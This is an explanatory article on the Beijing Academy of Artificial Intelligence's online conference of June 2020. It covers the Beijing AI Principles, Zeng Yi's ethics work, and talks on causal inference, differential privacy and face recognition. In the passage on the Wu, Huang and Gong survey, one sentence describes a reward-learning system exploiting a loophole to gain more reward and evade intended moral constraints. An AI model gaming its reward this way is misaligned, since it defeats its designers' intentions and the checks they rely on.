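# The 2020 BAAI Conference: ethics, governance and safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's online meeting

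## The academy and its work on AI ethics before June 2020

The 2020 BAAI Conference was the second annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese), a non-profit research institute backed by the Beijing government. It ran online from 21 to 24 June 2020, and one of its 19 forums covered AI ethics, governance and sustainable development. The academy, then nineteen months old, had already published a set of ethical principles, opened a research centre on AI ethics, held one conference in person and run a survey on privacy during the pandemic.

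### Founding, money and leadership

Beijing's science and technology commission and the city's Haidian District launched the academy in November 2018, aiming to make it one of the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended the founding on 14 November, as Deng reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). The city issued an action plan for AI the same day. Under the plan, the new institute was to build an open platform for AI services with universities and leading companies, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). By April 2019 these partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan, according to the news site Huanqiu.

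Deng wrote that the city and district gave the academy both direction and support. Beijing officials call it a "new-type" research institution, like the earlier institutes for brain science and quantum information. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), such institutions receive stable long-term support, give researchers more freedom to choose their direction and spend their funds, and are evaluated by milestones over long cycles. The academy's founding announcements gave no budget, but Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that its programme for individual scientists would support 100 people a year until 2021, each receiving more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 US dollars) annually. One full intake would therefore cost more than 50 million yuan a year.

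Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, became the first dean. He was still dean at the academy's first conference in October 2019, when Zhang Hongjiang chaired its council (Huanqiu, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*, 2019). Both men were still leading the academy at the start of 2020.

### The Beijing AI Principles

On 25 May 2019, six months after it was founded, the academy released the Beijing AI Principles. Its partners were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (one for automation, one for computing technology) and an industry league that involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) listed these partners a day later. The companies appear only through their league, which is a looser commitment than signing individually.

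Beijing was joining a crowded field. The timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) has Google publishing its principles in June 2018, IBM releasing a guide for designers that September, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, following on 22 May 2019, the same week as Beijing. (TechNode dates the Beijing text to 28 May, the date on the academy's own web post.)

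The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of fifteen short principles in three parts. Seven concern research and development. Developers should serve humanity and the environment, respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, consider the legal and social effects of their products, control risks, make systems fairer and easier to audit, include people whom AI would otherwise neglect, and share platforms so that nobody monopolises data. Three concern use. Users should know enough to avoid misusing a system, the people it affects should give informed consent and have a way to withdraw data or leave a service, and education should help them adapt. The five governance principles are caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment, cooperation across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that change as the technology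 does, detailed guidelines for particular fields, and long-term planning.

Two of the fifteen principles bear most directly on safety. One of them, "Control Risks", calls for continuous efforts to improve "the maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems", in order to secure the data, the system itself and its surroundings. This is safety in the engineering sense, and it applies to products already on the market.

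"Long-term Planning" goes much further, encouraging continuous research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI usually means a system that matches people across most tasks, and a superintelligence would far exceed them. The clause also recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. The mention of superintelligence is striking in a text that leading Chinese universities and a government-backed institute endorsed in 2019. But the clause assigns the research to nobody and attaches no money to it, and none of the fifteen principles provides for anyone to check compliance. TechNode judged the whole text "still not enough" in its headline.

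### Zeng Yi and the ethics centre

The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired intelligence. He came to ethics from technical research. The publications in his faculty profile, which X-MOL's *曾毅* reproduces, are mostly about spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses much as nerve cells do, and their use in drones and robots. Two papers, from 2016 and 2018, concern robot self-consciousness, including a robot's ability to recognise itself in a mirror. The profile also lists a course on the philosophy and ethics of AI among his teaching.

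*Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of Zeng's brain-inspired AI project, BrainCog, lists several advisory posts he took up from 2018. That year he joined a World Economic Forum council on values, ethics and innovation, and the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on kinds of AGI and their risks. In 2019 he joined the science ministry's national committee on AI governance and a World Health Organization expert group on AI in health, and in March 2020 he joined UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. By the time of the conference, Zeng was advising the Chinese government and two United Nations agencies while running the academy's own ethics work.

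In December 2018, five months before the Beijing principles came out, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu published *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a comparison of proposals from governments, companies and research institutes. Zeng's fellowship biography at the Berggruen Institute, *Yi Zeng*, lists mapping this global landscape as his task for the year. By the end of October 2020 he had counted at least 76 proposals. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng observed that none covered more than 70 per cent of the detailed topics, and concluded that the proposals should complement one another rather than compete. This conclusion had hardly changed as the number of proposals grew. His habit of comparing principles may explain why the Beijing principles cover such a wide range of topics, from jobs to superintelligence.

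Zeng directed the academy's ethics centre, whose name has varied. When Huang reported on the academy's progress in October 2019, it was called the centre for AI ethics and safety (the Chinese word, *anquan*, also covers security). The Berggruen biography gives the name as "AI Ethics and Governance". Zeng's own page, BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, lists him as founding director of the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. It is unclear when the academy settled on this last name, which omits "safety" and pairs ethics with sustainable development, as the ethics forum of June 2020 also did.

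### The first conference, October 2019

The academy held its first conference at Beijing's National Convention Center over two days from 31 October 2019. It advertised the meeting as an AI event for insiders, and Huanqiu reported that more than 1,500 researchers came. Most of the nine forums were technical, on subjects such as machine learning, chips and the mathematical foundations of AI, but one covered AI ethics, safety and governance. The organisers had invited several foreign specialists in AI ethics, including Wendell Wallach of Yale, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft and Danit Gal of Cambridge. Huanqiu wrote its report at the opening, before the forums took place, so it could name the scheduled speakers on ethics but not report what they said.

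In the opening speeches, Li Meng, vice-minister of science and technology, said that strong AI, meaning machines with human-like general intelligence, was still rather distant, and that weak AI, built for particular tasks, accounted for most applications. He warned against two mistakes. Some people took the present for the future, judging AI by the limited systems of the time and missing its strategic importance. Others took the future for the present, fearing that strong AI would arrive soon, before anyone was ready. Li called this second mistake *shenhua*, turning something into a god. He asked people to stay calm through AI's springs and winters, and to pay attention to its effects on ethics, law and society. Huang, speaking as dean, likewise described AI as still at an early stage.

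Li's advice is in slight tension with the clause on long-term planning that the academy had published five months earlier. The two do not contradict each other, since a person can think AGI is far off and still want research on its risks, which is roughly what the clause recommends. But a vice-minister who treats fear of strong AI as a kind of superstition gives people little reason to hurry with that research.

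### What "governance technology" meant

Chinese engineers were working mostly on nearer-term problems. Wu, Huang and Gong surveyed this work in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020). Huang is the academy's dean, so the survey also indicates how its leadership saw the field. The three used "governance technology" to mean the tools that put ethical principles into practice in models and products. They started from five demands that recur across published principles (privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness) and asked which techniques could meet each one.

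The main answer to the privacy problem was federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Horizontal federated learning suits organisations that hold the same kind of records about different people, such as two hospitals. Vertical federated learning is for those that hold different data about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with the same customers. Federated transfer learning may still work where neither the people nor the types of data match. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, had released an open-source system for federated learning, and a growing number of online finance firms in China were adopting the approach.

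This survey treats safety largely as robustness. A neural network can fail when someone alters its input very slightly. Changing a few pixels, for example, can stop a car's vision system from registering a pedestrian on a crossing. Engineers can look for such failures by testing the network on hostile inputs, but they can never try every input. Formal verification instead seeks a mathematical proof that the network behaves as specified for all permitted inputs. Even simple properties of a neural network are NP-complete to verify, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Complete verifiers raise no false alarms but cannot handle large networks, while incomplete ones scale better but sometimes report faults that do not exist. Wu and colleagues judged these methods immature for large modern systems.

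Two other kinds of tools support transparency and accountability. Explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one that people can read, such as a decision tree. Provenance systems log the data, models and decisions so that an auditor can work out who was responsible for an accident.

Fairness was harder to define. A lender might leave race and sex out of the data, or approve different groups at equal rates, or treat similar individuals alike, or ask whether the decision would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. These definitions can conflict, and the survey found no consensus on which to use. It also acknowledged that Chinese research on fairness was weak. Researchers in China knew little of the main international conference on fairness in algorithms, and computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers mostly worked separately. Chinese research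 was stronger on attacks and defences, where a Tsinghua team had won both sides of a 2017 contest that Google Brain organised.

The survey contains very little on long-term risk. It cites one review of research on AGI safety and describes how a system that learns from rewards may exploit a loophole to collect more reward than its designers intended, evading the moral constraints that the reward was supposed to encode. This problem matters more as systems grow more capable. The survey's five recommendations concern agreement on principles across disciplines and borders, joint research on governance tools, an open development platform with built-in ethical checks, well-defined test cases of social importance, and ethics education. Of the Beijing principles, they address "Control Risks" but include hardly anything on "Long-term Planning".

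### Privacy in the pandemic

In early 2020 the use of facial recognition in public health quickly became an urgent question. That March, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey* jointly with the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng co-directed, and Tsinghua's Schwarzman College. The survey covered views on facial recognition in daily life and in public health emergencies, and the partners promised to publish the results as white papers or open articles.

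In May the academy published a report on its website about the use and protection of private information during the pandemic, which very probably drew on that survey. Zeng later summarised it on a single slide. The survey had 1,137 participants, from every province of China and, among Chinese speakers abroad, from ten other countries. They did not feel that they could forget about privacy even in a pandemic. They were more willing to accept access to their facial data when security concerns were pressing. The slide mentions both government and very large companies here, but its wording leaves unclear whether they wanted the data or had raised the concerns.

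The slide gives no percentages, so the strength of either finding is hard to judge. If the answers came from the March call, the respondents also chose themselves by following a public link, and people who fill in a form about facial recognition probably care about privacy more than most. The result suggests that the concern existed across the country, but it doesn't show how common it was. Discussing pandemic technology, Zeng also said that very few AI applications have an end date announced before people start using them, and he saw announcing one as an example of AI that serves people.

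The pandemic also prevented the academy from gathering in a convention hall, as it had the previous autumn, so the organisers moved the June 2020 conference online.

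## Four days online: the programme, the speakers and the session on safety

The conference opened by video link on the morning of 21 June 2020, under the theme "the Next Decade of AI". Li Meng, the vice-minister who had also spoken at the 2019 opening, and Yin Yong, a vice-mayor of Beijing, gave addresses. Yin said that the pandemic had shown the importance of scientific exchange between countries, and that the city would bring in policies to speed up AI, covering talent, research, funding and applications. The Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government reported in *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020) that about 150,000 people watched online.

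The office published that figure on 23 June, while the conference was still running, so it cannot cover all four days and may cover only the opening ceremony. Even so, it is about a hundred times the number of researchers who came to the convention centre in 2019. Registration was free for the first time, as BAAI (2020) advertised, and the figure may include people who watched for only ten minutes.

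### The programme

The number of forums had grown from nine to 19. They fall roughly into five kinds:

| Kind | Forums |
|---|---|
| Theory and learning methods | Mathematical foundations; machine learning; reinforcement learning; graph neural networks; decision-making; knowledge; young scientists in machine learning |
| Language, perception and the brain | Natural language processing; search and data mining; machine perception; cognitive neuroscience |
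| Hardware and software | Architecture and chips; AI frameworks |
| Applications | Medicine; transport; pandemic response; start-ups |
| People and society | Ethics, governance and sustainable development; women in AI |

Three sessions were separate from the forums: a plenary called "The New Science of Cause and Effect", a round table on industry trends, and a closing session on AI safety, privacy and interpretability (how well people can understand how a system works). Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*, an invitation from one of the academy's partner companies, lists all three.

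In the days before the conference, the academy introduced forums one at a time on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, with abstracts of the talks. According to the abstracts, several speakers in the technical forums planned to discuss privacy, reliability or the opacity of neural networks, though the talks they gave may have differed.

### Five or six Turing Award winners

In its notices, the academy promised six winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but did not name them. Meituan Technology Team named five: Judea Pearl, Alan Kay, Manuel Blum, Joseph Sifakis and John Hopcroft. The city's Foreign Affairs Office also said there would be five. One winner may have withdrawn, or Meituan may have left one out, and the identity of the sixth is unclear. It is also unclear who appeared, because Meituan was inviting people to register, and the Foreign Affairs Office,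 writing on the third day, still said only that the conference "is expected to" bring the five together.

Pearl almost certainly gave the plenary on cause and effect. In his 2018 keynote, *The New Science of Cause and Effect*, he had set out to explain why data science needs an "engine" for reasoning about causes.

It is less clear what the other four spoke about in Beijing, though three of them lectured elsewhere around that time. Sifakis, who won the award in 2007, works on proving that systems behave as their designers specified. SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* reported that in a 2019 lecture in Heidelberg he compared a system's trustworthiness, its ability to behave as expected despite mishaps, with the criticality of its task, the damage that an error would do. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel argued that engineers cannot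 write a complete model of something as complex as driving, and that a single learned network running from sensors to steering is not trustworthy enough. They proposed a hybrid of written models and learned networks.

Hopcroft spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference a few weeks after the Beijing meeting. He expected AI to become as widespread as the power grid and the phone network, and thought that hackers might fight future wars. Chen (2020) reported in the magazine *Xinmin Weekly* that he therefore considered it vital to build AI with reliable software design methods that protect it from attack and failure. On 15 June, six days before the conference, Blum and Lenore Blum gave an online lecture on a more speculative subject, a computer architecture for conscious AI. *Distinguished Lecture Series-Professors Manuel & Lenore Blum* (2020), from Peking University's CFCS, reports that nearly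 1,000 people watched. Hopcroft and the Blums may have used the same material at the BAAI Conference. It is harder to guess what Kay, a pioneer of object-oriented programming and the personal computer, talked about.

### Pearl on cause and effect

In *From the Management of Uncertainty to the Management of its Causes*, Pearl distinguishes three types of question: predictions, interventions and counterfactuals. In medicine, a prediction question might be how likely patients who take a drug are to recover. An intervention question is what would happen if doctors gave everyone the drug. A counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it.

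Pearl arranges the three as rungs of a ladder and puts current machine learning on the lowest, as the China Computer Federation (CCF) explains in a digest of his work. Three months before the conference, Boston Global Forum's *Professor Judea Pearl and the Causal Revolution* (2020) quoted him as saying that such systems "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection" and so cannot be the basis for strong AI.

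An invented example shows the difficulty. A hospital has 200 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) |

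The drug is associated with better recovery in both mild and severe cases, but with worse recovery overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2021) defines as a trend that appears in several groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It arises here because the patients who took the drug were sicker to begin with.

A system that learns only correlations will correctly predict that a patient who took the drug has a 58 per cent chance of recovery. Finding the drug's effect requires holding the mix of mild and severe cases fixed. If all 200 patients took it, 90 per cent of the mild half and 50 per cent of the severe half would recover, or 70 per cent overall. If none took it, 60 per cent would recover. The drug therefore raises recovery by ten points, even though the recovery rate was 14 points lower among patients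 who took it than among those who didn't.

The system should not always compare like with like. Suppose a second hospital has the same table, but its doctors chose who got the drug by tossing a coin, and "mild" and "severe" describe the patients a week *after* treatment. Here the drug itself has made people sicker, since 80 of the 100 who took it became severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not. The bottom row is therefore the correct one to use, and the drug lowers recovery by 14 points.

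The two hospitals have identical data and need opposite decisions. A million more patients would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. The two cases differ in what causes what, and the table does not contain that information. Pearl proposes supplying it in a structural causal model, which combines a diagram of causes, equations for how each variable depends on its causes, and rules for working out interventions and counterfactuals.

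Counterfactuals are harder still. In the second hospital, the coin toss shows that about 58 in every 100 patients would recover with the drug and 72 without it. These figures are equally consistent with a drug that harms 14 people and helps nobody and with one that harms 42 and helps 28. Even a perfect experiment of this kind cannot identify which patients belong to which group.

Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's wider criticism of AI by displaying causal abilities he had thought beyond them, but that his theory of causation remains valuable. This seems right. No amount of data like the table's can reveal which hospital it came from, but language models also learn from text in which people describe experiments, mechanisms and mistakes. Pearl was too quick to infer a limit on all machine learning from a limit on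 one kind of data.

### Hidden causes and uncertain effects

The first hospital could correct its figures because someone had recorded how ill each patient was. Lin Wei, a statistician at Peking University, planned to speak in the mathematics forum on the afternoon of 21 June about what to do without such records. The usual tool is an instrumental variable, which changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way.

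Suppose the first hospital's drug supply varies from week to week for reasons unrelated to the patients. In good weeks, 60 per cent of patients take the drug and 66 per cent of all patients recover. In bad weeks, 20 per cent take it and 62 per cent of all patients recover. Recovery is four percentage points higher when the share of patients treated is 40 points higher, so treating everyone instead of nobody should raise recovery by ten points, which is the right answer. This method works without knowing who was severely ill, provided that the drug helps mild and severe cases equally.

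Such an instrument is hard to find. In the abstract that BAAI (2020) published, Lin wrote that the classical assumptions are unlikely to hold in modern machine learning. He planned to review ways of relaxing these assumptions when there are several causes or very many candidate instruments. He also hoped these methods could make AI algorithms easier to interpret and explain, though he did not say how.

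Lihua Lei of Stanford spoke about predicting how treatments affect individual patients, in the young scientists' forum that Michael Jordan of Berkeley chaired on the morning of 24 June. Doctors increasingly use machine learning to estimate how much a treatment will help people of a given type. According to Lei's abstract, these methods are generally poor at showing how uncertain their estimates are. His remedy draws on conformal inference, a way of turning any prediction into a range. In its simplest form, the statistician sets some cases aside, measures the prediction errors on them, and makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 90 per cent of those cases.

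In a randomised experiment where everyone follows the assigned treatment, Lei's ranges have guaranteed average coverage, whatever process generated the data. Outside experiments, coverage is approximately right if the researcher has a good estimate of either who tends to get treated or how outcomes vary. Existing methods fell well short of their stated coverage even in simple models. Lei's guarantee holds on average over the population, so the ranges may fail for a small group of unusual patients. Outside experiments, it also requires that no hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome, which was the problem Lin wanted to solve.

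### Counting the cost to privacy

In the same forum Su Weijie, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, was to present work with Jinshuo Dong and Aaron Roth under the title "How Private Are Private Algorithms?" They started from differential privacy, a mathematical definition from 2006 that limits how much one person's record can affect what an algorithm reveals. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Engineers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

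In the abstract, which BAAI published three days before the conference, Su identified a weakness in how the 2006 definition handles repeated use. Each new analysis of the same data leaks a little more information, and the definition does not give a tight bound on the total. The simplest rule sums the values of ε, which overstates the total, so engineers add more noise than they need and lose accuracy.

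Su and his co-authors measured privacy by how well an attacker can guess whether a particular person's record is in the data. The attacker can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a miss. Their definition, f-differential privacy, sets a minimum rate of misses for every rate of false alarms. In its most important special case, Gaussian differential privacy, the attacker's task is at least as hard as telling from a single random draw whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on some number μ. A smaller μ makes the guess harder.

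Under this definition the squares of μ add up, so a hundred analyses with μ = 0.1 give a total μ of 1, where simple addition would give 10. After one such analysis, an attacker who accepts a 5 per cent rate of false alarms has about a 6 per cent chance of detecting someone who is in the data. After a hundred, the chance is still only 26 per cent. The three also proved that, over many analyses, every privacy guarantee of this general kind comes to resemble the Gaussian one. This matters for training neural networks, because a private training method may use the data thousands of times, adding noise at each step.

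Of the results in these talks, Su's most fully pairs a problem with a remedy, but it covers only what an algorithm's output reveals. It does not limit who may collect the data, and the concern in the academy's pandemic survey had been access to facial data.

### Opaque networks and open environments

Liu Jia, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, chaired the cognitive neuroscience forum on 22 June and proposed studying artificial neural networks much as neuroscientists study brains. Neuroscientists record from single cells, scan the brain at work, model its behaviour and study what is lost when part of it is damaged, and each of these methods has a counterpart for artificial networks.

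In his talk, Liu planned to apply a fifth method, reverse correlation, to VGGface, a network that identifies faces. Researchers using this method typically add random noise to a picture many times, note which noise patterns lead to each judgement, and average those patterns to produce an image of the features that matter. Liu's team applied it to the task of telling male faces from female ones. People and VGGface relied on similar information, mainly the coarse structure of the face. AlexNet, a network that classifies objects, did not, so the similarity may depend on what a network has learned to do.

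Liu's abstract described this as illuminating the black box "for the first time". That overstates its novelty, since Wu, Huang and Gong were already surveying tools for explaining networks that year. The finding also concerns one narrow task, and two systems can use the same information but process it differently.

Liu Bing of Peking University addressed a different weakness in the search and data mining forum on 23 June. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which a system meets only the kinds of thing it met in training, but self-driving cars and chatbots work in an open world. Liu's remedy was continual learning, in which a system keeps learning on the job as people do. He added in his abstract (BAAI, 2020) that such systems seem to need human-level intelligence to work well, which the algorithms of the time could not provide. Continual learning also carries a risk, because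 a car that keeps learning after passing its safety test may no longer behave as it did in the test.

Two other speakers in that forum were to describe problems that engineers could not solve alone. Liu Huan of Arizona State University planned to explain that disinformation, which was then spreading with the pandemic, is hard to detect because there is so much of it, it changes quickly, fact-checking takes a lot of resources, and human psychology helps it spread. He called for research across disciplines. Pei Jian of Simon Fraser University thought intelligent search was changing how people think. He listed fairness, privacy and safety among its challenges, which he said went far beyond technology. Neither abstract offered a specific technical remedy.

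### The closing session and loss of control

The conference's closing session, as listed by Meituan Technology Team, covered safety, privacy and interpretability. It is unclear who spoke or what problems and remedies they presented. Meituan's Chinese notice probably used the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so the session might have dealt mainly with hackers and data leaks.

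The abstracts for the mathematics, cognitive neuroscience, search and young scientists' forums do not mention loss of human control over AI. Liu Bing came closest by writing about human-level intelligence, but his concern was that machines had not yet reached it. The dangers that speakers planned to discuss came from systems that leak data, mislead doctors or fail in unfamiliar surroundings. These are four technical forums out of 19, and speakers in the others or in the closing session may have raised the loss of control.

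## The forum on ethics, governance and sustainable development

The academy's forum on AI ethics, governance and sustainable development met online on 22 June, the second day of the conference. Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich gave a lecture there called "AI and Sustainability", according to the university. This is the only talk known for certain to have taken place. It is unclear who chaired the forum, who else spoke and whether a discussion followed. It is also unclear what part Zeng Yi played, though he directed the academy's ethics centre and was an obvious person to organise the forum.

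Lütge's argument is also unknown. His title could refer to what AI can do for sustainability, for example by predicting harvests, or to whether AI is itself sustainable, given the electricity that large models use and their effects on society. A lecturer could easily be hopeful about the first and worried about the second.

The forum's name had changed since 2019, with "sustainable development" replacing "safety". An essay that Zeng wrote in mid-2020 is the best guide to what the academy's ethics centre meant by the new term. The essay is undated, but in it Zeng calls a United Nations report of 12 June 2020 recent. He may have said similar things at the forum, but nothing connects the essay to a talk there.

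### Why sustainable development

United Nations members adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 as targets for 2030. In his Huanqiu essay, Zeng pointed out that China's national AI plan and governance principles already called for AI that supports sustainable development. The UN Secretary-General asked for the same in his 12 June roadmap for digital cooperation. Oxford had started an initiative on the subject and the United Arab Emirates had opened a centre in Dubai. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a yearly summit and was collecting examples of AI projects that served the goals.

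The goals therefore gave Chinese and foreign researchers an agenda that their governments had already accepted. They also suited a conference about the next decade because they are meant to be met by the end of it.

Zeng thought AI could help with nearly all of them. To reduce hunger, for instance, a machine-learning model combined with a climate model could forecast a region's harvest. Image processing could then monitor the growing crop and warn farmers early of pests and disease, and better logistics could bring the food to the people who needed it. Other systems could test climate policies in simulation, sort rubbish, detect tax evasion and money laundering, or reconstruct damaged heritage in three dimensions.

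### When a good cause is not enough

Zeng then warned that using an AI system in one of these fields does not by itself advance sustainable development, and may instead hold the field back. He proposed looking at a system's long-term effects on society and the environment. To count as sustainable, a system must keep doing good in its field and moving the field towards its goal, and the people running it must keep watching for technical and social risks and avoid them as far as they can.

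His clearest example is the classroom camera that reads pupils' expressions to judge how well they are concentrating. Education is one of the 17 goals, and Zeng was enthusiastic about software that adapts lessons to each pupil. But he rejected the cameras, even assuming that a computer can correctly read a pupil's state of mind from the face. The cameras may invade pupils' privacy, make them less active in class and cause resentment. He thought this resentment could grow over a whole school career into a dislike of AI itself. He mentioned, as a sign of such a reaction, that people were already developing ways to stop cameras from detecting faces.

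In slides from late 2020, Zeng wrote that someone who has been monitored by an AI system for 18 years is unlikely to want to study AI as a profession, and may prefer to invent something that defeats surveillance. He added that pupils should improve their behaviour through observation, reflection and education, and that the cameras had worsened relations between teachers and pupils.

Zeng's argument is strong because better engineering would not solve the problem, since more accurate cameras would only let schools monitor pupils more closely. His prediction of a lasting dislike of AI is weaker. He cited no study for it, and hardly any pupil in 2020 could have spent a whole school career under such cameras. His argument holds without the prediction, though, because pupils lose privacy from the first day.

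The second example concerns personal data from the pandemic. Zeng accepted that collecting and analysing it had played a key part in early warning and emergency management. But under World Health Organization norms and the rules of several Chinese ministries, as he summarised them, only the departments that needed the data could use it, and only during the epidemic. Anyone who wanted it for something else afterwards had to ask the people concerned for consent again. He therefore objected both to collecting too much data and to reusing it without consent.

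In this case a system can become unacceptable without any change to its code. Suppose a city traces infections by recording which shops and stations people visit, and a year later its police use the same records to look for people who owe fines. The records may be accurate, but the people in them agreed at most to the first use. A review before launch could not have settled the matter, so somebody has to check again when the emergency ends. Zeng did not say who should check, or who decides that an epidemic is over.

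His third example is the health code, a QR code on a phone through which people in China showed their infection risk. Many older people had trouble using phones or did not use them at all, and Zeng asked how the codes and the services built on them could benefit this group. He was less critical of the codes than of the classroom cameras, saying that such cases challenged the aim of sharing technology's benefits fairly but not calling the codes themselves unsustainable. That seems reasonable, because the problem is fairly simple to fix. A building can accept paper certificates or have someone at the door to help, while everyone else keeps using the code.

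Zeng also counted automation as a negative use of AI if its designers pursue it for its own sake and forget the goal of decent work for people. He preferred new jobs in which people and machines cooperate, leaving people more time for creative work.

A case in his slides shows how cooperation can also go wrong. Food-delivery companies, including the academy's partner Meituan, used algorithms to plan their riders' trips. The riders had kept their jobs and worked with an AI system every day. But when some delivered faster, the system set shorter delivery times for the others, and riders who were late lost money. They could meet the shorter times by breaking traffic rules, at the risk of their lives.

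### What the standard leaves open

Zeng's standard rules out two common defences of an AI system: that it serves a good cause and that it works accurately. The standard is less useful when a system helps with one goal and harms another. He worried, for example, that AI teaching might not reach pupils in remote mountain areas. Suppose that an AI tutor raises exam scores by ten points in the cities, where 60 per cent of pupils live, and makes no difference in villages without a good connection. The national average rises by six points, which helps with the goal on education, but the gap between city and village widens by ten, which harms the goal on inequality.

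He would presumably want to bring the tutor to the villages, and he would be right. But a ministry that cannot reach them for another five years still has to decide whether to start in the cities now. The standard requires lasting benefit but sets no limit on how much inequality is acceptable in the meantime, or for how long.

It also has no measure of environmental harm. Zeng named long-term effects on the environment as part of the test, yet all the harms in his essay are social, such as lost privacy, biased recommendations and unequal access. He did not discuss AI's electricity use. By his own reasoning, even a model that helps forecast the climate should be assessed for the electricity it uses.

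### Face recognition and the police

The hardest case for Zeng's argument is face recognition, one of his own examples of a good use. Under the goal of peace and justice, he recommended it without conditions for finding lost children and criminals and for protecting social and national security. Later in the same essay, according to Huanqiu, he observed that many face recognition systems identify women much less reliably than men, and that systems supporting security decisions can be biased against people with certain skin colours, but he did not apply these observations to the police.

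Errors matter more in this setting than in a classroom. In an invented example, cameras scan a million people passing through a city's stations, 100 of whom are wanted by the police. The system recognises 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others, producing about 1,000 false alarms. About 92 per cent of the people it picks out are therefore innocent. If men and women pass through in equal numbers and a false match is twice as likely for a woman, two-thirds of these innocent people are women.

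Perfect accuracy would remove the false alarms, but Zeng's objection to the classroom cameras would still apply, because he rejected them even if they worked. People who know that cameras identify them in every street may also lose privacy, behave more cautiously and come to resent the technology. Residents would find these cameras harder to escape than pupils find those in classrooms, since pupils eventually leave school.

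Zeng's rule about pandemic data, which required fresh consent for reuse, is also hard to apply to police searches. To find one lost child, a system has to compare that child's face with the faces of everyone who passes. If somebody changes the list of names, the same cameras can be used to find a debtor, a journalist or a protester. The police cannot ask a suspect for permission to search, so they would need other limits that the essay does not propose, such as a judge's approval for each search, a short list of serious crimes and a date for deleting the footage.

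Zeng could fairly have defended some police uses by arguing that the benefit is large, the intrusion is small and no milder method would do. Finding a kidnapped child is worth far more than learning that a pupil is bored, which a teacher can see anyway, and a search for one child can be brief and narrow. Respondents to the academy's pandemic survey had weighed privacy against security in much the same way.

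He did not make that argument, however, and it would not justify everything that "social and national security" might include. He judged the classroom cameras by their long-term effects on people, but he judged the police cameras by their purpose, which is the mistake his essay warns against. Applied consistently, his standard would probably permit a time-limited search for a missing child and reject the permanent identification of everyone in a public place.

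Zeng seems to have found it difficult to decide when surveillance is acceptable in schools too. Right after his criticism of classroom cameras, his slides turn to "the other side", bullying among pupils and by teachers, and include a report about a Japanese city that planned to use AI to prevent it. If a school may watch pupils to protect them from violence, then watching them is not always wrong.

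### The think tank and the other proposals

Zeng was also concerned that AI could widen inequality between countries, because it was developing fastest in those that were already rich and technically advanced. He called this the Matthew effect, the tendency of those who have much to receive more. He therefore thought that countries leading in AI should share their technology, and that China had a duty to contribute.

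He proposed that China add detailed plans for the Sustainable Development Goals to its national AI strategy. He also proposed that it set up a think tank, an online case library, a store of shared resources and a public service platform, all open to the world. Companies, universities and institutes would jointly run a public-interest research programme that accepted applications from any country. They would publish the results openly and give particular support to poorer countries and to those in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad.

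The AI for Sustainable Development Goals (AI4SDGs) Think Tank had launched by late 2020, when Zeng included a picture of the launch in his slides. Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN under-secretary-general, took part. The launch may have taken place at the June forum, a natural occasion for it, but the slide gives no date or place. The same slide names an AI4SDGs Cooperation Network, of which Zeng was the founding director, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*.

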